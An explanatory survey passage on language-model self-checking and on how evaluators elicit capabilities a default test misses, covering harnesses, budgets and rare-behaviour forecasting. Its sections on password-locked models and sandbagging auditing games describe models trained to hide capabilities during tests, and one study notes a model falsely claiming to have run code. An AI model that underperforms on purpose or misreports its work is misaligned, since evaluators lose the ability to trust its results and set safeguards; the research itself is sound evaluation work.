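Training can make the verdicts much better. Han and colleagues first trained their models on examples that contained an answer, a critique and, where necessary, a revision. They then used reinforcement learning with one reward for a correct first answer and another for a correct verdict on it. The 7B model changed as follows:

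| Stage | Verdicts that were right | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.3% | 93.0% | 40.9% |
| After training on examples | 71.7% | 84.1% | 49.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 75.6% | 75.3% |

By the same rough calculation, the final model accepted only about 9% of wrong answers. If 30 of 100 answers were correct, about 79% of the answers it accepted would be correct, but it would reject about seven of the 30 correct ones.

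Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, asked whether learning to check also helps a model solve problems. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 Instruct models with GRPO for 1,000 steps, rewarding one copy for solving problems and the other only for judging its own answers correctly. The second copy judged equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

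| Starting model | Right verdicts, before | Right verdicts, trained to solve | Right verdicts, trained to check | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The models in this table checked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Learning to solve problems did not reliably improve checking, although it helped the 7B model almost as much as learning to check did. The copies that had learned only to check solved about as many problems as the others, with shorter answers that averaged 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 for the 7B model.

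There are signs that the ordinary training was weak, which would make the solving results less impressive. Han and colleagues measured the untrained 7B model at 75.6% on MATH-500, whereas Chen and colleagues report 70.9% for the copy trained to solve and 74.7% for the copy trained to check. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two groups sampled answers. On AIME 2024, however, the untrained model scored lowest, at 11.0%, compared with 16.3% for the solver and 19.4% for the checker. Learning to check therefore probably helped with hard problems, but its benefit on easier ones is uncertain.

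### How good a checker has to be

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* gives a mathematical condition, for problems with a fixed number of steps, under which it helps a model to retry the steps it rejects. Let e₊ be the chance that it accepts a wrong step, and e₋ the chance that it rejects a correct one. With unlimited attempts, checking improves accuracy if and only if

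e₊ + e₋ < 1

This condition requires only that the model accept correct steps more often than wrong ones, so even a weak checker can help. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same error rates on single steps as on whole answers, about 60% and 7%, they would add up to 0.67, which meets the condition because it is below 1.

The two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. The paper's formulas then give these results:

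| Checker | Accepts wrong steps | Rejects correct steps | Problems solved | Average steps attempted in a successful solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35% | 10 |
| Lenient | 60% | 7% | 50% | 11 |
| Strict | 7% | 60% | 82% | 27 |

The strict checker gives the best accuracy if the model has unlimited attempts. But if the model may attempt only 20 steps, it usually uses them all before it finishes. The researchers therefore conclude that wrongly rejecting correct steps is the more harmful error when computation is limited.

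They tested these ideas on small models, with 1 to 16 million weights, that learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking generally improved accuracy, but one multiplication model rejected so many correct steps that it lost much of the benefit. Learning to label steps also made some models better at multiplication when they did no checking during the test, which agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues.

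Reinforcement learning did not make the small models better at checking their steps. In multiplication, they mostly became more lenient, rejecting fewer correct steps but accepting more wrong ones. The researchers suggest that wrongly rejected steps used up the limited attempts available during training, so accepting more steps was the easiest way to increase reward.

The condition also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a model fails a step because it lacks the ability to do it, another attempt will probably fail too, and the researchers show that the limit on wrongly rejected steps then becomes stricter. A language model reviewing its answer also has the old attempt in its context, and may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The chat models in the 2023 experiments did this often enough to lower their scores.

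### Checks that confirm the answer

Trained reasoning models check their work often, but the checks seldom change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used a language model to find each place where a solution stated a possible final answer, then compared each answer with the one before it.

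More than 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

A high confirmation rate doesn't by itself mean that the checks are poor. If 95% of a model's answers are correct, a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. A solution that confirms the same correct answer five times also adds five confirmations to the count. A better measure is how many wrong first answers the model later corrects. If 70% of first answers and 73% of final answers are correct, reflection has removed, on balance, one error in ten, which is still a small gain for a process that can use up to half of the tokens.

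Kang and colleagues counted only the text after the first complete answer, so they left out checks of earlier steps. *Self-Verification Dilemma* includes those checks and uses GPT-5 to classify each one. In solutions by Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and roughly 85% to 95% of these rechecks confirmed it.

Both studies found that models reflected more on the easier problems in MATH-500 than on AIME problems. We would expect the opposite if models checked mainly where errors were likely. This pattern helps explain why so many checks find no errors.

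Models can therefore skip much of the checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* describes a program that looks up similar past checks and prompts the model to move on if they rarely found an error. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with little change in accuracy. Kang and colleagues instead stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared. This used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, about as much as reflection had added.

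If reflection rarely corrects an answer, it is less clear why training on reflective solutions works so well. Kang and colleagues cut solutions at different points, from the first statement of an answer to the sixth, and trained two Instruct models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

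The researchers suggest that repeated reflection shows a model several routes to the same answer. But they selected solutions that stated the correct answer more than six times, so the training text contained many confirmations and probably few corrections. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether models can learn from examples to correct errors.

### The same reasoning with and without a doubt

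Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reflection directly in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* by continuing the same partial solutions with and without expressions of doubt. They studied eight reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 14 billion weights, and found about 13,400 points where a model had written an expression such as "wait" or "hmm". From each point, they sampled eight continuations that kept the expression and eight in which the model could not use any of nine such expressions.

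Reflection helped mainly at points in its reasoning from which the model already sometimes reached the correct answer. There, it made the answers less varied and the correct one more common. It helped little where no sampled continuation had succeeded. Smaller models also expressed doubt often but gained less from it. Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection mostly makes a model more consistent at reaching solutions it could already find.

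This resembles sharpening, except that it happens within a single answer. However, the researchers used small samples to judge whether a solution was still within reach. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so more samples would probably have found solutions from some of the points that seemed hopeless. The models could also still check silently when they could not write "wait", which would make reflection look less useful than it is. The results are also limited to problems the model could sometimes solve, because the researchers kept only those it solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts.

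In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues interrupted incorrect reasoning with one of three additions. A sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped modestly at points where no continuation had succeeded. A relevant hint from a much stronger model helped far more, while a hint about an unrelated problem did little. At these points, the models seem to have lacked information more than a prompt to recheck their work. The relevant hints did not reveal the final answer, but they may have supplied some of the reasoning.

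### Choosing one answer from many

The usefulness of repeated sampling also depends on how accurately answers are checked. Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that when tests or a proof checker can recognise a correct solution, every gain in coverage becomes a gain in performance. Without such a check, they used majority voting or reward models, which are trained to score answers. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred samples, though coverage continued to rise.

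*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) explains why voting reaches a limit. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with its other answers scattered. A hundred samples will almost certainly include the correct answer, but a vote over enough samples will pick the wrong one.

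Weighting each vote by a score raises the limit if correct solutions score higher on average. Suppose the vote counts only answers that the checker in the earlier example accepts. The correct answer then has a weight of 0.20 × 0.93 = 0.186 and the common wrong answer 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.180, so the correct one narrowly wins. But if the checker accepts that wrong answer 63% of the time instead of 60%, the wrong answer wins again. A model may well accept its own most common mistake more often than it accepts other errors.

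Chen and colleagues report that their models' verdicts improved majority voting after the models had learned to check answers. Plain voting already works well on problems that a model usually gets right. In tests by Huang and colleagues, voting over nine answers raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2%. When copies of the model criticised one another's answers instead, using the same number of responses, accuracy reached only 83.0%.

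Voting cannot find rare solutions, so a user has to rely on the checker. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 10,000 answers will include about 100 correct ones. The checker that accepts 93% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones would accept 93 correct answers and 5,940 wrong ones, so only 1.5% of the accepted answers would be correct. Han and colleagues' improved checker would raise this to about 8%. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, a checker that still accepted 93% of correct answers would have to accept less than 1% of wrong ones.

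## What evaluators do about capability that a default test misses

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge what people could do with it, including people who will try harder than the testers did. Many developers base their safety plans on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If a test misses such a capability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

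*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind tests for dangerous capabilities, describes a typical procedure. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, identify abilities that would appear before the dangerous one, and design tasks that require those abilities. They then try to get the model to do the tasks. If it succeeds, the developer stops until it has taken sufficient precautions. A failure is harder to interpret, because it is evidence that the model can't do the task only to the extent that the evaluators tried thoroughly.

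*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. This definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

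The definition leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which makes sense if users can only send prompts. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also fine-tune the model, so the developer has to consider what abilities they could get by doing so.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its task, passes on its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. Its effect can be very large, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this benchmark, a model explores unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and is scored by comparing the number of actions it takes with a human baseline.

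OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The same model's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

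The organisation that runs the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public, with costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

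| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

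A tester who tried every effort level with only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the other harness, Astra's lowest score was 34 points higher than that, and every run cost less.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model achieves with features its developer designed for it. The higher score better reflects what Astra can do for users, since OpenAI's products include these features.

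Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an ARC Prize representative saying that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't mention that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter.

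### Budget per attempt and number of attempts

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget.

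Epoch also made less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved only the first two problems in the benchmark run. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might never have found them. Pass@k reflects only the number of attempts, so a tester also has to vary how much the model may spend on each attempt.

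Finding the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computation, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Even so, most of the other 63 problems were attempted only two to five times each, and three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%.

A test can also miss capability because of the answer format it requires. An OpenAI model's proof of another Erdős result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version also had to prove an earlier theorem that the paper could cite. A model could find a valid argument for one of the 68 problems and still fail to write it in Lean within $300.

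By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not measure Astra's performance. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, so failure under Epoch's budget poorly predicted which problems would remain unsolved.

Outside users sometimes find a capability before evaluators do. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, as the first to get GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from Epoch's collection of open problems. Epoch then reproduced the result in its own harness, where three other models also solved it at least some of the time.

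The UK's AI Security Institute found that tests with fixed token budgets can underestimate what models, especially newer ones, can do in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and other fields. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent with more computation, and that tasks which take human experts longer also need more tokens. A token limit that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's, which would make progress look slower than it is.

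### Tests in which the hidden capability was known

Evaluators usually can't tell how much a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues hid a capability themselves so that they could measure this. They fine-tuned a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could also test the model with the password.

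Fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden performance.

Reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score answers but no demonstrations, recovered most of the performance in coding. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so produced almost no correct solutions to reward.

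Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, so their results are weak evidence about prompting. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested prompting more seriously in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform on some tasks. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

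That team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Two of the harmless models improved more than Cedar did, and irrelevant prompts sometimes helped harmless models as much as any prompt helped the sandbagging ones. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activations, the team classified only one of the five models correctly.

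Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained each model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then kept the highest-scoring version. This recovered all of the hidden performance wherever they tried it, although some of the tests on Oak took place after the game. Even with access to training, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time.

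| Method | Result for the models that hid a capability |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Unreliable |
| One demonstration of the same task | Recovered all of the hidden performance |
| One demonstration of a different task | Often worked for Cedar but not for Oak, which underperformed on only one task |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement |

Taylor and colleagues note that training models not to refuse had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). They suggest that those studies often used training examples closer to the test.

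Hidden capabilities that arise naturally may be harder to recover than those deliberately hidden behind a password. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained from scratch with a password needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given the password later.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's hidden capability. On a set of computer-security tasks, the password raised Oak's score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 36. The extra 23 points can't have come from removing the password lock alone. Choosing the best-scoring version after each run probably inflated the gain as well.

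Harmless models improved too, and one gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training because the opponent always responded the same way. A model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration, without learning to play.

This matters to anyone asking whether a base model already had an ability, but it may not matter to a developer that plans to publish the model's weights, because users could train the model the same way.

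Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to separate the two by restricting how much of the model can change. They expect a model to need less change to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. They fine-tune a small fraction p of the available parameters and calculate

R = score with fraction p trained / score with all of them trained

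One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The model learned nothing when too few parameters were trained, and the difference between the behaviours no longer showed when all of them were.

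The method therefore needs a suitable fraction and good control behaviours. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, and they studied how readily a model shows a behaviour rather than whether it can solve a hard task. A similar experiment could test whether a base model needs less change to learn to check its work than to learn an unrelated habit.

### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare for a small test

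A small test will probably miss some rare behaviours that are likely to appear once many people use the model. If a behaviour has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each answer, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of finding it. Over 10,000 queries, the chance that it appears at least once rises to about 63%.

Usually, some queries are much more likely than others to produce the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability of a query. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the user takes one answer to each, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

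1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The researchers forecast the highest probabilities in a large set of queries from those in a small one. They don't need to see the behaviour first, because they can calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's token probabilities. In their data, the logarithm of the highest probability moved towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries increased tenfold. Here is a simple example in which the exponent halves each time:

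| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test with 1,000 queries would probably not show the behaviour, but according to the forecast, a much larger set would include a query that produces it one time in ten.

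Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once were less precise, typically off by about a factor of 20 even when based on 1,000 queries.

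Most of these tests checked for one exact answer, so they missed the same information when it was worded differently. The method also relies on later queries resembling the tested ones, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when one fails.

### Current guidance and its costs

Testers can't try everything, so published guidance is meant to balance thoroughness against effort. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems, offered an example protocol that it intended not to be overly conservative. METR says its guidelines describe a level of elicitation that a small, experienced team should be able to achieve within a month.

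AISI describes more elaborate methods, such as software that guides a model through repeated revisions or has several copies criticise one another. Whether they help depends on the model and task. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, having copies criticise each other worked less well than taking a simple vote.

Developers have sometimes omitted even basic methods. The LessWrong post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N sampling, though Anthropic believed the effect was small. The post lists fine-tuning on similar tasks as a bonus, but a commenter objects that it should be a key part of safety testing.

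Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on examples of the task being tested, but acknowledge that this is not always practical. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's solutions may disrupt its own way of working, and open-ended research may have no ideal solution to train on. Developers can use reinforcement learning instead if testers can judge the results and the model sometimes succeeds.

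Setting the token budget involves a similar compromise. If the budget is too low, testers underestimate the model, but AISI warns that if it is too high, they pay for tokens that don't improve the estimate. A sensible approach is to raise the budget until the score stops improving, though MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

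A safety margin allows for improvements that come after the test. METR published a short report on how researchers could estimate one. If a developer plans to add safeguards when a model scores 50%, and expects better tools and prompts to raise the score by 15 points, it should add them once the score reaches 35%. The margin may need to be large, since changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points.

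### When the best of many attempts is misleading

More thorough elicitation can also overstate what a user would obtain, since a best-of-many score counts a success even if the user could not pick out the correct answer. This matters less when the user can check the answers. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked, and Lean can identify a valid proof among thousands of failures, so the best-of-many score is a realistic measure of what a determined user could achieve on these tasks. But someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may have no safe or cheap way to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

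Jones and colleagues raise the related concern that a search for prompts that produce a behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts.

Evaluators should report the score for a single attempt alongside the score for many, and say who or what picked the final answer. If users would have to rely on a majority vote or the model's own judgement to choose an answer, evaluators should test that method too.

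### What a test report should state

A reader needs to know the conditions of a test to interpret its score. Epoch's official run with GPT-6 Astra is a good example because the institute published most of the necessary details:

| What to report | Epoch's official run |
|---|---|
| Model | A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra |
| Prompt and harness | Published code, with memory, a to-do list and the ability to delegate work to other agents |
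| Tools | Command line, text editor, Lean, Python, algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access |
| Budget | One attempt per problem, up to $300 and 72 hours |
| Selection method | A program accepts only proofs that pass Lean's checks |
| Result | 2 of 68 problems solved |
| Score at other budgets | Not measured systematically |

The last row matters because a single score doesn't show whether the model had reached its limit or was still improving when the budget ran out. The additional attempts give a rough idea. If we count only the cheapest solution to each problem, Astra had solved two problems at $300, three at $363, four at $405 and five at $617. These figures don't form a proper curve because the setup and number of attempts varied, and Epoch suggests a more systematic study.

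A report should describe a model's failures as carefully as its successes. In the official run, Astra produced no valid Lean proof for 66 of the problems in one attempt with these tools and $300. Reporting that Astra could not solve them would have been wrong for at least three, because Epoch published its solutions to those three alongside the official score.
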